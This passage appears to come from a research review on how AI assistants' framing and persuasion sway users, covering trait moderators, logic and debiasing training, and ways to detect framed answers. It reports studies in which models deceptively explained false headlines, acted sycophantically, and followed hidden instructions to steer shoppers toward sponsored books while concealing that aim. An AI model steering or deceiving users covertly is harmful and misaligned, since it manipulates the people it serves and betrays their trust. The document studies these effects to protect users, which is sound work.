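Researchers usually measure a trait with a short test or questionnaire, then check whether high scorers shifted less than low scorers. Most of the experiments in the table below used the puzzles, quiz questions, headlines and search pages described in earlier sections. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a decision with no single right answer. In the experiment, 240 people ranked three anonymized drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI system that argued for a particular ranking, then ranked them again. For half the participants, the system adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, while the evidence and the recommendation stayed the same. Adapting the arguments raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%.

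The sizes in the table, except those for the search pages and the stocks, compare an average person with someone one standard deviation higher on the trait, which usually means higher than about 84% of people. The figures for headlines are sums of the published coefficients.

| Study | Trait | What the researchers measured | People with more of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Fluid intelligence | Odds of a right answer with right advice, divided by the odds with wrong advice | Less affected (ratio × 0.69) |
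| Shaw and Nave | Need for cognition | Same ratio | Less affected (ratio × 0.83) |
| Shaw and Nave | Trust in AI | Same ratio | More affected (ratio × 2.81) |
| Jones and colleagues | Need for cognition | Chance of being persuaded | Less affected (3.9 points lower) |
| Jones and colleagues | Self-rated experience in physics, logic or probability | Chance of being persuaded | No less affected |
| Danry and colleagues | Cognitive reflection | Extra belief in false headlines after a deceptive explanation, compared with an honest one | No clear difference (1.06 points instead of 1.03) |
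| Danry and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of the topic | Same extra belief | More affected (1.09 instead of 0.96) |
| Danry and colleagues | Trust in AI | Same extra belief | More affected (1.40 instead of 1.06) |
| Xu and colleagues | Familiarity with the issue | Change in attitude after an AI summary | Less affected by summaries of benefits (0.19 points less per unit of familiarity); no clear difference for harms |
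| Xu and colleagues | Trust in AI | Change in attitude after an AI summary | More affected by summaries of benefits (0.25 points more per unit of trust); no clear difference for harms |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated investment expertise | Susceptibility to the AI's advice | Less affected, in an exploratory analysis |

In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people's odds of solving a problem were about 16 times as high when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. The ratio would be about 11 (16.07 × 0.69) for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, about 13 for someone equally far above average in need for cognition, and about 45 for someone equally high in trust. More intelligent people were less affected, but wrong advice still hurt their performance a lot.

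Part of this advantage has little to do with resisting advice. Someone who can solve the bat-and-ball problem alone will often get it right whichever answer the assistant gives, so skill at puzzles itself narrows the gap. The student's decision about the job has no correct answer to work out in this way. Shaw similarly told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments are a clean demonstration with structured reasoning tasks, not a complete map of how people use AI.

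People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, may be protected partly because they consult the assistant less. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, they did so less often and solved more of the problems on which it was set to give a wrong answer. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not clearly less likely to adopt a wrong answer (p = 0.41). The pooled data, which are better evidence of checking, show that among people who had consulted a wrong assistant, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with about half the odds of adopting its answer rather than correcting it. In the second experiment, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted who followed the assistant, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice, so it could have missed differences in people's ability to tell them apart.

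Jones and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition lowered the chance of being persuaded by 3.9 percentage points, in experiments where conversations with the assistant changed between 42% and 84% of people's final answers. Need for cognition was one of ten subscales in their questionnaire. After they corrected for testing all ten, the result for persuasion narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but the result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009).

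Cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning an answer that seems right, ought to matter even more, but it gave no clear protection in Danry and colleagues' experiment. On false headlines, the estimated difference was only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They note that earlier research had linked cognitive reflection to spotting false news without AI, and suggest that people may stop reflecting when an apparent fact-checker has already given a verdict. Their test of cognitive reflection had only three problems, so it may have been too crude to detect a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

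### Knowledge of the topic and trust in AI

Knowing about the subject protected people in some experiments but not in others. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, each unit of familiarity with an issue reduced the effect of a summary of benefits on attitudes by about half of its average size, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of summaries of harms. Less expert investors in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also seemed more susceptible. However, this analysis was exploratory, and being more open to an AI's advice overall is different from being more sensitive to its framing.

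Participants in Jones and colleagues' study answered more questions correctly in fields where they rated themselves as experienced, but they were no harder to persuade in those fields. On probability questions, those who rated themselves as experienced were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036), though this could be a chance result among several comparisons.

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines less than others did, but deceptive explanations removed most of that advantage. After an honest explanation, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge lowered belief in a false headline by 0.18 points, compared with only 0.05 after a deceptive one. The paper reports that knowledgeable people were more inclined to believe false headlines when deceptive explanations accompanied the verdicts (β =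 0.18, p = 0.02), but that coefficient is only one part of the calculation, and adding the others gives the figures above. People also rated their knowledge only after judging the headline, and a persuasive explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

Trust in AI is a more consistent predictor, and went with a larger effect in all three projects in the table that measured it. In the search experiment, people who trusted AI more shifted their attitudes more after summaries of benefits. After summaries of harms, their intentions and policy views shifted more, but trust made no clear difference to their attitudes. In the headline experiment, people who trusted AI more were more susceptible to a wrong verdict given without an explanation, and adding an explanation did not change how strong that link was.

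But it is unclear whether trust led people to follow the AI's advice or following the advice led them to report more trust, because Shaw and Nave, like Danry and colleagues, measured trust after the task. To rule out the second explanation, researchers would have to measure trust before participants see any advice, ideally on an earlier day.

### Seeing one wording or both

Older research on framing, done without AI, helps explain why reasoning ability protects people so unevenly. In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that when the same students saw both versions of the disease problem, those who chose the same program both times tended to have higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In 2008, they reported a result that seems to conflict with this. When each student saw only one version, the framing effect was about the same size for students with high and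 low scores.

In 2003, Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir reported a similar contrast for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. A single frame swayed people who enjoyed thinking just as much as people who didn't, but those who enjoyed thinking made more consistent choices when they saw both frames.

People who see both versions get a hint that something is wrong, because the second problem looks familiar and the numbers match. If they remember their first answer, they can ask whether they have a reason to change it. More able people are better at working out that 200 saved and 400 dead describe the same outcome, and more reflective people are more likely to try. People who see only one version have nothing to compare it with, and "200 people will be saved" doesn't look like a mistake, so they have no particular reason to use the skills they have.

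We can put this in terms of two steps. A person has to think of the other wording, and then has to recognize that it describes the same facts and adjust their judgment. Suppose able people manage the second step 90% of the time and less able people 50% of the time, and that a frame shifts anyone who misses either step by 50 points. If the experimenter supplies both wordings, everyone completes the first step:

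> able people: 50 × (1 − 0.9) = 5 points
> less able people: 50 × (1 − 0.5) = 25 points

With only one wording, suppose that one person in ten thinks of the other without help:

> able people: 50 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 45.5 points
> less able people: 50 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 47.5 points

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same difference in ability can produce a 20-point advantage in one experiment and a 2-point advantage in another. A user who asks an assistant a question normally gets one answer in one wording, so the second calculation is more relevant.

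A 2006 paper on numeracy by Ellen Peters and colleagues complicates this account. People rated students' work from exam scores, which were described to some as 74% correct and to others as 26% incorrect. Those who read "correct" gave higher ratings, and the gap was larger among less numerate people, even though each person saw only one wording.

The two-step account can explain this if numerate people think of the other percentage on their own. Subtracting 26 from 100 takes almost no effort, and someone comfortable with percentages may do it automatically. Turning an answer about deaths into one about survivors is not much harder, but people may be less used to it. If so, numeracy should help the student handle a stated 40% chance of failure, but not the missing wages.

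More numerate people can also be more susceptible to some presentations. In the same paper, Peters and colleagues described a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no gain or loss. Highly numerate people found the bet more attractive when not winning meant losing five cents, even though that made it strictly worse. The researchers proposed that comparing $9 with such a small loss made $9 feel like a lot of money. Less numerate people didn't show this preference, perhaps because they drew less meaning from the comparison.

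### Professional philosophers

Philosophers are a useful test case because examining arguments is their job and most have studied some formal logic. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields on a version of the disease problem and variants of the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save five from a runaway trolley.

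The philosophers' answers depended on the wording of the disease problem and on the order in which they read the trolley cases. These effects were substantial, and no smaller than among the other academics. Philosophers who said they already knew about such framing effects, who reported a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issues were affected no less than other philosophers.

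Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effects either, even though these participants had years of practice at inventing variations on a case. Telling people to reflect may therefore not be enough, because they may not think of the description that matters, or may not change their mind when they do.

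Comparing philosophers with other academics is more informative than comparing them with the general public, because both groups had advanced education. The result makes it unlikely that a career in philosophy gives people strong general protection against framing. It doesn't isolate the effect of logic courses, though, because the philosophers chose their field. If people drawn to philosophy were unusually susceptible to begin with, their training could have helped them and still left them no less susceptible than other academics. Nothing in particular suggests this, but the study can't rule it out. The dilemmas also concerned life and death, where philosophers may have competing principles that different wordings bring to mind. A question about a job or a product might produce a different result.

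### Why these results don't settle the claim about training

None of the traits discussed so far is training in logic. The closest measure in the AI experiments is Jones and colleagues' question about participants' experience in logic. People who reported more experience were no harder to persuade (p = 0.92). But only four of the 30 quiz questions were logic problems, participants rated their own experience, and only 3% of ratings across the three fields were "Advanced". The result doesn't support the claim that logic training protects people, but it is too weak to refute it.

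If people who had studied logic were clearly harder to persuade, that could be because of who chooses to take the course. Suppose students who choose logic were half a standard deviation higher in need for cognition than other students. By Jones and colleagues' estimate, they would be about two percentage points harder to persuade before their first lecture. Adjusting for need for cognition would remove this difference, but the students may also differ in intelligence, interest in argument or trust in AI.

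Small samples are another problem, because a difference between two shifts is much harder to detect than a shift. Take the case where two framed answers pull untrained users 20 points apart and logic graduates 10, with equal numbers in each group. The average shift is 15 points. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer and opinion is about evenly divided, the margin of uncertainty (the standard error) for the average shift is 1/√N, where N is the total number of people. For the difference between the groups it is 2/√N. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error:

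> to detect the average shift of 15 points: N = (2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 350
> to detect the difference of 10 points: N = 4 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 3,140

The second experiment needs nine times as many people. Researchers can reduce both numbers by asking each person many questions, as Danry and colleagues did, but most choose their sample size to detect the average effect. An experiment that finds "no significant difference" between high and low scorers therefore often couldn't have detected a moderate one. False positives are also common, because researchers who test several traits against several outcomes will find some significant differences by chance, especially if they didn't specify the comparisons in advance. Danry and colleagues describe their result for cognitive reflection as exploratory, and Rahman and colleagues say the same of theirs for expertise.

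Some large gaps remain because the research hasn't been done. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares AI and human persuaders but leaves cognitive style, digital literacy and prior knowledge to future research. None of the experiments in the table tested whether any trait changes how people respond to two equivalent wordings from an assistant, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure.

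### Who is more easily moved?

The best evidence is that people who trust AI more are moved more, though some of that trust may come from having followed its advice. People with a lower need for cognition also seem more susceptible, but the difference is modest and may come partly from how often they consult an assistant. People with lower fluid intelligence are more vulnerable to wrong answers on puzzles, and people with lower numeracy are more affected by the wording of some percentages. Neither result shows that these people are more easily moved by an answer that leaves something out.

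How sure a person is of their answer to a particular question can matter more than any of the reasoning traits. Among Jones and colleagues' participants who started with the right answer, an assistant had an estimated 82% chance of talking them out of it if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. That 22-point difference is more than five times the difference associated with one standard deviation of need for cognition. The same person can therefore be much easier to move on one question than on another.

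Confidence is a poor substitute for judgment, however, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, so a student who was already certain about quitting would have less reason to ask.

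## Does teaching logic or critical thinking make people harder to mislead?

Logic training can protect a student from an assistant's framing only if it improves the student's reasoning and the student then applies that improvement to ordinary answers that aren't labeled as logic problems. Psychologists have long doubted the second step, although medieval schools taught logic to train the mind in general. In the early 1900s, Edward Thorndike found that practice at one task did little for another, even a similar one. People who practiced estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, improved little at rectangles of a different size and shape. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett argue in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988) that psychologists gave up too soon on the idea of such transfer, because some rules carry over to new problems much better than others.

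### Wason's card task

Much of the research on logic training uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this rule is true?

> If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. Only a card with both a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, so either of these could break it. The B and the 4 don't matter, because the rule doesn't apply to consonants and an even number can go with any letter. In general, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so a person checking it has to look at the cases where p is true and the cases where q is false.

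People often overlook the 7. *In Defense of Logical Minds* (Bringsjord, Noel and Bringsjord, 1998) estimates that about 5% of educated people solve the puzzle. Yet people have no difficulty with a familiar version, such as checking that every sales receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back. They turn over the receipts for more than $20 and the ones with no signature.

Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, argue that people normally reason with practical rules tied to a purpose, such as checking whether someone has permission to do something, rather than with the rules of formal logic. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a rule that one must satisfy a precondition before taking an action, about 60% of people solved it, compared with 20% for the original. The new version was just as abstract, so familiar content can't explain the improvement.

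### Do logic courses improve logical reasoning?

In 1986, Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and another colleague tested whether instruction helps with the card task. As Lehman and colleagues summarize the results, neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor an entire logic course improved performance. A brief lesson on obligations did, especially on problems that people could understand as obligations. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the benefit of practical lessons like this lasted at least a week or two.

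These researchers were testing their own theory, but a separate set of experiments gave a similar result. Lessons on the logic of "if" helped people only with arbitrary versions of the card task, while other kinds of lesson helped more widely. This is discouraging if the goal is to help people judge an assistant's advice, because that advice is about practical matters such as jobs and treatments rather than arbitrary rules.

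The content of the lessons also matters. Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues gave people one of four kinds of training before a test of reasoning with words such as "if" and "or". One group studied formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Two groups learned what the words mean, one through truth tables and the other through realistic contexts. A control group practiced a different type of reasoning. Training in derivations was not significantly better than the control training, but both kinds of training in meaning were, and a second experiment found the same pattern. A first logic course normally covers truth tables as well as derivations, so the result counts against only one part of it.

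Jacqueline Leighton tested 116 undergraduates at the beginning and end of first-year courses in symbolic logic. The students changed their strategies for solving problems, but their scores improved only moderately.

The gains may also fade. *Teaching Basic Ideas in Logic Using E-learning Tools* (Øhrstrøm, Sandborg-Petersen and colleagues, 2017) describes logic courses for communication students at Aalborg University in Denmark. Students judged whether random syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a group, were valid. Before any teaching, they typically got about 61% right, while guessing would give 50%. A traditional course with exercises on paper produced no significant improvement. In a later course, students who practiced with an interactive proof tool rose from 65.1% to 70.6%. Twelve students took the test again eight months later. The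 paper reports their score as 62.8%, but its published counts of 195 right and 130 wrong answers come to 60.0%. By either figure, most of the improvement had disappeared.

One of the syllogisms these students found hardest contains only true statements:

> Some parents are male.
> Some doctors are parents.
> Therefore some doctors are not male.

The argument is invalid, because both premises could be true in a world where every doctor was a man. To see this, students have to ignore what they know about doctors and imagine that world. One-sided advice poses a similar difficulty, because nothing in it looks false.

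*In Defense of Logical Minds*, by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, blames such disappointing results on poor teaching. It compares logic with arithmetic. When Bringsjord gave a fractions problem to an audience at a major university, quite a few professors had forgotten how to divide fractions, but nobody would conclude that people can't learn arithmetic. According to the paper, schools in New York State teach students to manipulate logical symbols, but not to show that a conclusion doesn't follow, use diagrams, or translate a problem from English into symbols. Bringsjord taught all three skills with Hyperproof, a program that combines diagrams with formal proofs. At the start of his course, 20% of students solved the card task, and at the end more than 80% solved a formal equivalent. Two further courses gave similar results.

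Bringsjord and colleagues describe no control group, and the final problem was similar to the coursework. In one exercise, for example, students had to rewrite the card task so that a computer program could solve it. The results are good evidence that most students can learn to solve such puzzles, but they don't show whether the students reason better about anything else.

Some evidence suggests that logic courses have wider benefits. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, compared a Hyperproof course with a traditional one and found that students' gains carried over to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Quintana and Schunn (2019) examined the records of almost 15,000 undergraduates who had started in health, science or engineering. After an introductory logic course, students' grades rose relative to those of other students,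 especially if they had started with low grades (d = 0.18). The effect is small, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Some students may have taken logic just as they were becoming more serious about their studies, and better grades don't show that a student has become harder to mislead.

### Do statistics and critical thinking do better?

Training in statistics has a stronger record on everyday problems. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. The psychology and medical students improved at problems about statistics and research methods, while the law and chemistry students didn't. The law, medical and psychology students improved at conditional problems like Wason's. The researchers suggest this came from practice in reasoning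 about causes in psychology and medicine, and about permissions and obligations in law, rather than from learning formal logic.

The table shows a smaller comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly, adjusted for admissions test scores.

| Students | Statistics and methods: first year | Statistics and methods: third year | Conditional: first year | Conditional: third year |
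|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social science branches (32 students) | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Psychology, natural science branches (17 students) | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry (56 students) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The first-year and third-year students were different people. The researchers split the psychology students into two groups only after finding that the overall gain was smaller than at Michigan. The apparent decline among 17 students could easily be chance. The large gain in statistics and methods among social science students agrees with the Michigan results and is more credible.

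A problem from the test suggests how such training could help with framing. A mayor defends an unpopular police chief by announcing that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. The mayor's figure is true but means little without that comparison. Similarly, the student deciding about the job, on hearing that 60% of people who quit get a good result, could ask what percentage of people who stay get one. However, the test was multiple-choice, so the graduate students only had to recognize the missing fact among the options, whereas a reader of an assistant's answer has to think of it.

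Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave people brief lessons on the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. People then used statistical reasoning more often, and used it better, on a wide range of problems. In other experiments with the same principle, training removed the influence of people's existing beliefs from their written justifications, but not from their quick ratings of how strong an argument was. Most people who read an assistant's advice don't write a justification, so the quick rating is probably closer to how they judge it.

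Traditional critical thinking courses produce only small improvements, but teaching students to diagram arguments may work better. Students who use this method divide a text into claims, connect the reasons to the conclusion and add any objections. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, evaluated a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students diagrammed arguments from professional philosophy papers. The 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, correctly at the end than at the beginning, while 56 other students improved by about 0.5 (d = 0.71). The seminar students also wrote better essays, according to a grader who didn't know who had taken the seminar.

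Some of that advantage arose because the seminar group started 1.5 questions behind, and students with lower initial scores tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the benefit at 1.5 questions. They couldn't assign students at random, but they tried to recruit the comparison group from people who had wanted a place in the seminar. The comparison group had no equivalent course, so some of the benefit may come from the 5.5 hours a week seminar students spent on problem sets, or from individual feedback, rather than from the diagrams.

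Evidence from ordinary philosophy classes is harder to interpret. Harrell's *Visualizing Arguments Improves Critical Thinking Skills* followed 269 students in introductory courses at Carnegie Mellon University over two semesters. Students who drew at least three correct diagrams on the final test improved by 22 or 23 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points for the others. But drawing a correct diagram requires understanding the argument, so good reasoners would be in the first group whether or not diagrams had helped them. Students had also chosen their own class sections. Comparing sections that taught diagrams with sections that didn't would have been more informative.

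Diagrams could help with some frames more than others. In the Princeton seminar, students drew a dashed box for each assumption an argument needed but didn't state. That habit might lead the student to notice a claim such as "you are falling behind", but it is less likely to reveal the lost wages, which the diagram would also leave out.

### Training against bias

Some training targets errors of judgment directly. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested roughly hour-long computer games and roughly half-hour videos. Each covered three biases, such as favoring evidence for what one already believes or relying too much on the first number one sees. The videos explained the biases and suggested remedies, including considering other explanations and looking for opposing evidence. The games also had players make decisions, told them how biased those decisions were,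 and gave them practice.

The games reduced bias by at least 31.9% immediately and 23.6% at least two months later. The figures for the videos were 18.6% and 19.2%. People improved even on types of problem that the training hadn't covered. The framing effect was not among the six biases, though, so we can't infer from these percentages how much the training would reduce it.

Sellier (2019) tested the training in a more realistic setting. Business students played one of the games either before or after they worked on an unannounced case in one of their courses, so those who played later served as an untrained group. The case asked whether to go ahead with a race, and going ahead was the worse choice. Students who had already played made better decisions and wrote fewer arguments for racing. The benefit remained after the researchers accounted for grades, work experience and cognitive reflection.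 The researchers note in a PsyPost article that this was a single field experiment and that others need to repeat it in different settings.

This is the most encouraging evidence that training can protect people, because the students had to use what they had learned without a reminder. But it supports using a game that gives personal feedback on biased decisions, which is very different from a semester of formal proofs.

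### From better reasoning to protection from frames

People who get better at reasoning tests may still be swayed by framing. The Michigan medical students improved at statistics, but Morewedge and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which physicians, like patients, reversed their preferences between treatments when the odds were stated as mortality instead of survival. The physicians and the students were different people, so medical training could still have helped a little. But like the results for philosophers, the finding suggests that people can have the skill and fail to use it when a choice is framed.

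The earlier two-step illustration helps to explain why. People who were better at adjusting for the other wording gained only two points (a shift of 45.5 instead of 47.5), because just one person in ten thought of that wording. With the same invented numbers, suppose a course taught half of all people to think of it, and half of those still went on to adjust:

> 50 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 37.5 points

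A logic course is more likely to help people adjust for a framing than notice it, since it teaches students to prove that two statements are equivalent when an exercise supplies both. A habit of asking for the opposite figure, such as the death rate when given the survival rate, could help more.

None of the courses or games described above tested people on an AI assistant's answers. The trial in Pakistan, where physicians accepted flawed recommendations from ChatGPT, had no untrained group for comparison because all the physicians had taken a course on evaluating AI. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its influence, but a warning is much less thorough than training. The debiasing games explained each bias and gave players practice and feedback. Feedback also made people less willing to follow an unreliable assistant in the experiments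 by Jones and colleagues.

### A trial that would test the claim

To find out whether logic training protects users, researchers would need to randomly assign people who had never studied logic to one of three courses of equal length. One group would study formal logic, and another would learn to look for missing facts and opposite wordings. The third would take an unrelated course with just as much homework and feedback, so that extra attention from teachers couldn't explain a difference. Several weeks after the courses ended, everyone would make a series of decisions with an assistant's help. Nobody would mention the courses, because the study should measure whether people use their training without being reminded of it.

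Each participant would see only one version of each answer, chosen at random, and could ask follow-up questions as in ordinary use. The answers should be of several types, since training might help with some and not others.

| Assistant's answer | Example | Sign that training helped |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence frame | A 60% chance of a good result, or a 40% chance of no good result | The two wordings lead to more similar decisions |
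| Emphasis frame | Only the extra study time, or only the lost wages | More people ask about the missing consideration, and decisions differ less |
| Presupposition | Advice on how to tell the boss, which takes the decision to quit for granted | More people question whether to quit |
| Invalid argument | "Everyone who passed studied full time, so you will pass if you do" | Fewer people accept the conclusion |
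| Accurate and balanced advice | Both percentages and the main reasons on each side | People still use the advice |

The invalid arguments would test whether the course had taught logic. If logic students rejected more of these but were just as easily swayed by the first two types, the course would have worked, but the claim about framing would still be wrong. The balanced answers matter because a course could reduce framing effects by making students distrust everything an assistant tells them, including good advice.

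For the two types of frame, the measure of protection is how much smaller the shift is in the trained group than in the untrained group. By the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 3,140 people in two groups to detect a protection of 10 points reliably if each person made one yes-or-no decision. Asking each person to make 12 decisions, six under each frame, reduces the number considerably:

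> N = 4 × (2.8 / 0.10)² / 12 ≈ 261

This assumes that people differ in how readily they say yes but that framing affects them all equally. Differences in susceptibility to framing would raise the number.

Dropouts would raise the required number of participants further. In Lehman and colleagues' study, nearly half of the Michigan chemistry students left the program, and those who left tended to have lower scores. If a logic course also lost its weaker students, those who finished would look better even if they had learned nothing. Researchers should therefore compare everyone they assigned to each course, including those who quit. If 30% of people drop out and gain nothing, an average protection of 10 points shrinks to 7, and the required number rises to about 261 / 0.7² ≈ 533 for two groups, or 800 for three.

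Oversubscribed courses are a practical place to run such a trial, because drawing lots for places creates a fair comparison group. The Princeton seminar had more interested students than places, but the researchers had to follow the university's normal enrollment procedure, so they could not draw lots. Each seminar also had only fifteen students, so a trial would need several universities or much larger classes.

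## How can a user find out that an answer is framed?

Users can't count on noticing a slant by themselves. Few people in the co-writing experiments thought the assistant had influenced them, and a shopping experiment had a similar result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalog at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that listed the sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five recent models.

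When a model had hidden instructions to steer people toward sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. Only 22.3% reported any bias afterward. When the model also had instructions to hide its aim, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), and only 14.6% reported bias. People who suspected bias could usually identify the books the model had favored, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place. Promoting a product goes beyond framing, so a change of emphasis alone is presumably even harder to notice.

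People also have trouble recognizing an assistant that agrees with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and half noticed no difference. Those who noticed one tended to attribute it to the task or to how they had written their prompts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 7% of participants' written comments described a sycophantic assistant as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a non-sycophantic one. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) sensed that the gap between their own opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, but by much less than the researchers measured.

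Users also can't judge whether an answer is framed by how much they like it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an assistant as less satisfying and less trustworthy when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Yet in a test where the other party in the conversation pushed back, the assistant gave the right answer 81.9% of the time with those instructions and 59.6% without them.

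### When people do feel influenced

Participants in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues were more aware of what had happened to them. They saw real market data, along with an argument for and an argument against investing in each company. The software assigned the model, GPT-5.4, one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking. When the model tailored its arguments, it tied each one to a detail of the participant's life, such as their job, age, income or household.

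After ranking the stocks again, participants rated how much the assistant had influenced their decision. The average was 5.20 out of 7 with the tailored arguments and 4.46 without them (d = 0.41). The tailoring changed people's decisions and made them feel more influenced, but seven other ratings, including trust in the assistant and the correctness of its advice, showed no clear difference.

Rahman and colleagues' set-up may explain the contrast with the co-writing experiments. The screen showed each person's first ranking beside the assistant's during the conversation, so people who changed their minds could compare their new answer with their earlier one. The assistant also argued openly for its ranking, whereas an autocomplete suggestion can feel like the writer's own next thought. Participants also noticed the tailoring, rating the advice as far more personal when the assistant used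 their details (5.57 against 3.39).

A user who feels influenced may still not know which emphasis was responsible. The experiment also can't show whether awareness protects people, because participants rated the influence only after giving their final ranking. It may not, since people whose first ranking differed most from the assistant's moved the most toward the assistant's ranking, even though they judged its advice less correct than others did. They moved more partly because they had further to go.

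Experiments that told people about a slant beforehand have had mixed results. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped people identify promoted books, but 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without labels. Two studies on political topics had more encouraging results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation with a persuasive model helped protect people against its persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who received the stronger of two messages about a model's political bias found the model less persuasive (d = −0.31). Noticing a frame may therefore not be enough, and a user may still need to counter it, for example by supplying the fact that the answer left out.

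### Six steps, starting with the user's own answer

The student deciding about the job can look for a frame without having studied logic. The six steps below are a proposal, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own answer first | How far the assistant moved you | Researchers measure influence this way; little on its value as a habit |
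| Ask the mirrored question in a fresh conversation | Advice that follows your wording | Direct tests on models |
| Restate every probability both ways | An equivalence frame | Direct tests on models; indirect for people |
| List the premises and assumptions | A presupposition or a missing link | Plausible; indirect |
| Ask for the opposing case and what was left out | An emphasis frame | Plausible; indirect |
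| Check one decisive premise elsewhere | A false premise | Experiments in which assistants cited sources |

Before consulting the assistant, the student could write: "Keep the job, 65% sure. What matters: study time, wages, tiredness." They would then write another note after reading the answer. If the new note reads "Quit, 60% sure", something in the answer changed their mind, and they can look for it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a reversal of someone's position from a change in how strongly they hold it. Recording confidence lets the student notice the second kind of change, such as a large drop from 90% to 55% sure that leaves their decision the same.

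The student can also use the list of considerations to check what the assistant left out. If "wages" is on the list and the assistant never mentions them, the student can see the omission. This check won't catch considerations the student has never thought of.

Users can't tell whether an answer was framed just from whether it changed their mind. Good information also changes minds, and a framed answer can keep an opinion from changing. A one-sided answer in favor of keeping the job, for example, would leave this student's opinion unchanged, when a balanced one might have changed it.

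There is little evidence that answering the question themselves first protects people, apart from experiments with interfaces that require it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed 520 people who discussed a personal decision with a model. Those who asked the model to decide for them shifted more than the rest (1.16 against 0.89), but they may have been more open to influence from the start, as the paper acknowledges.

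### The mirrored question, with numbers

To test for gain–loss framing, the student writes two versions of the question that differ only in one sentence:

> If I quit my job, I have a 60% chance of a good exam result. Should I quit?
> If I quit my job, I have a 40% chance of not getting a good exam result. Should I quit?

Each version of a question needs its own conversation, because a model can't reliably set aside what it has already read. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. On a log-odds scale of how strongly a model leaned toward "yes" or "no", GPT-4.1's answers with the personal details differed from its answers without them by 3.85 on average. Telling the model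 to ignore the details increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24.

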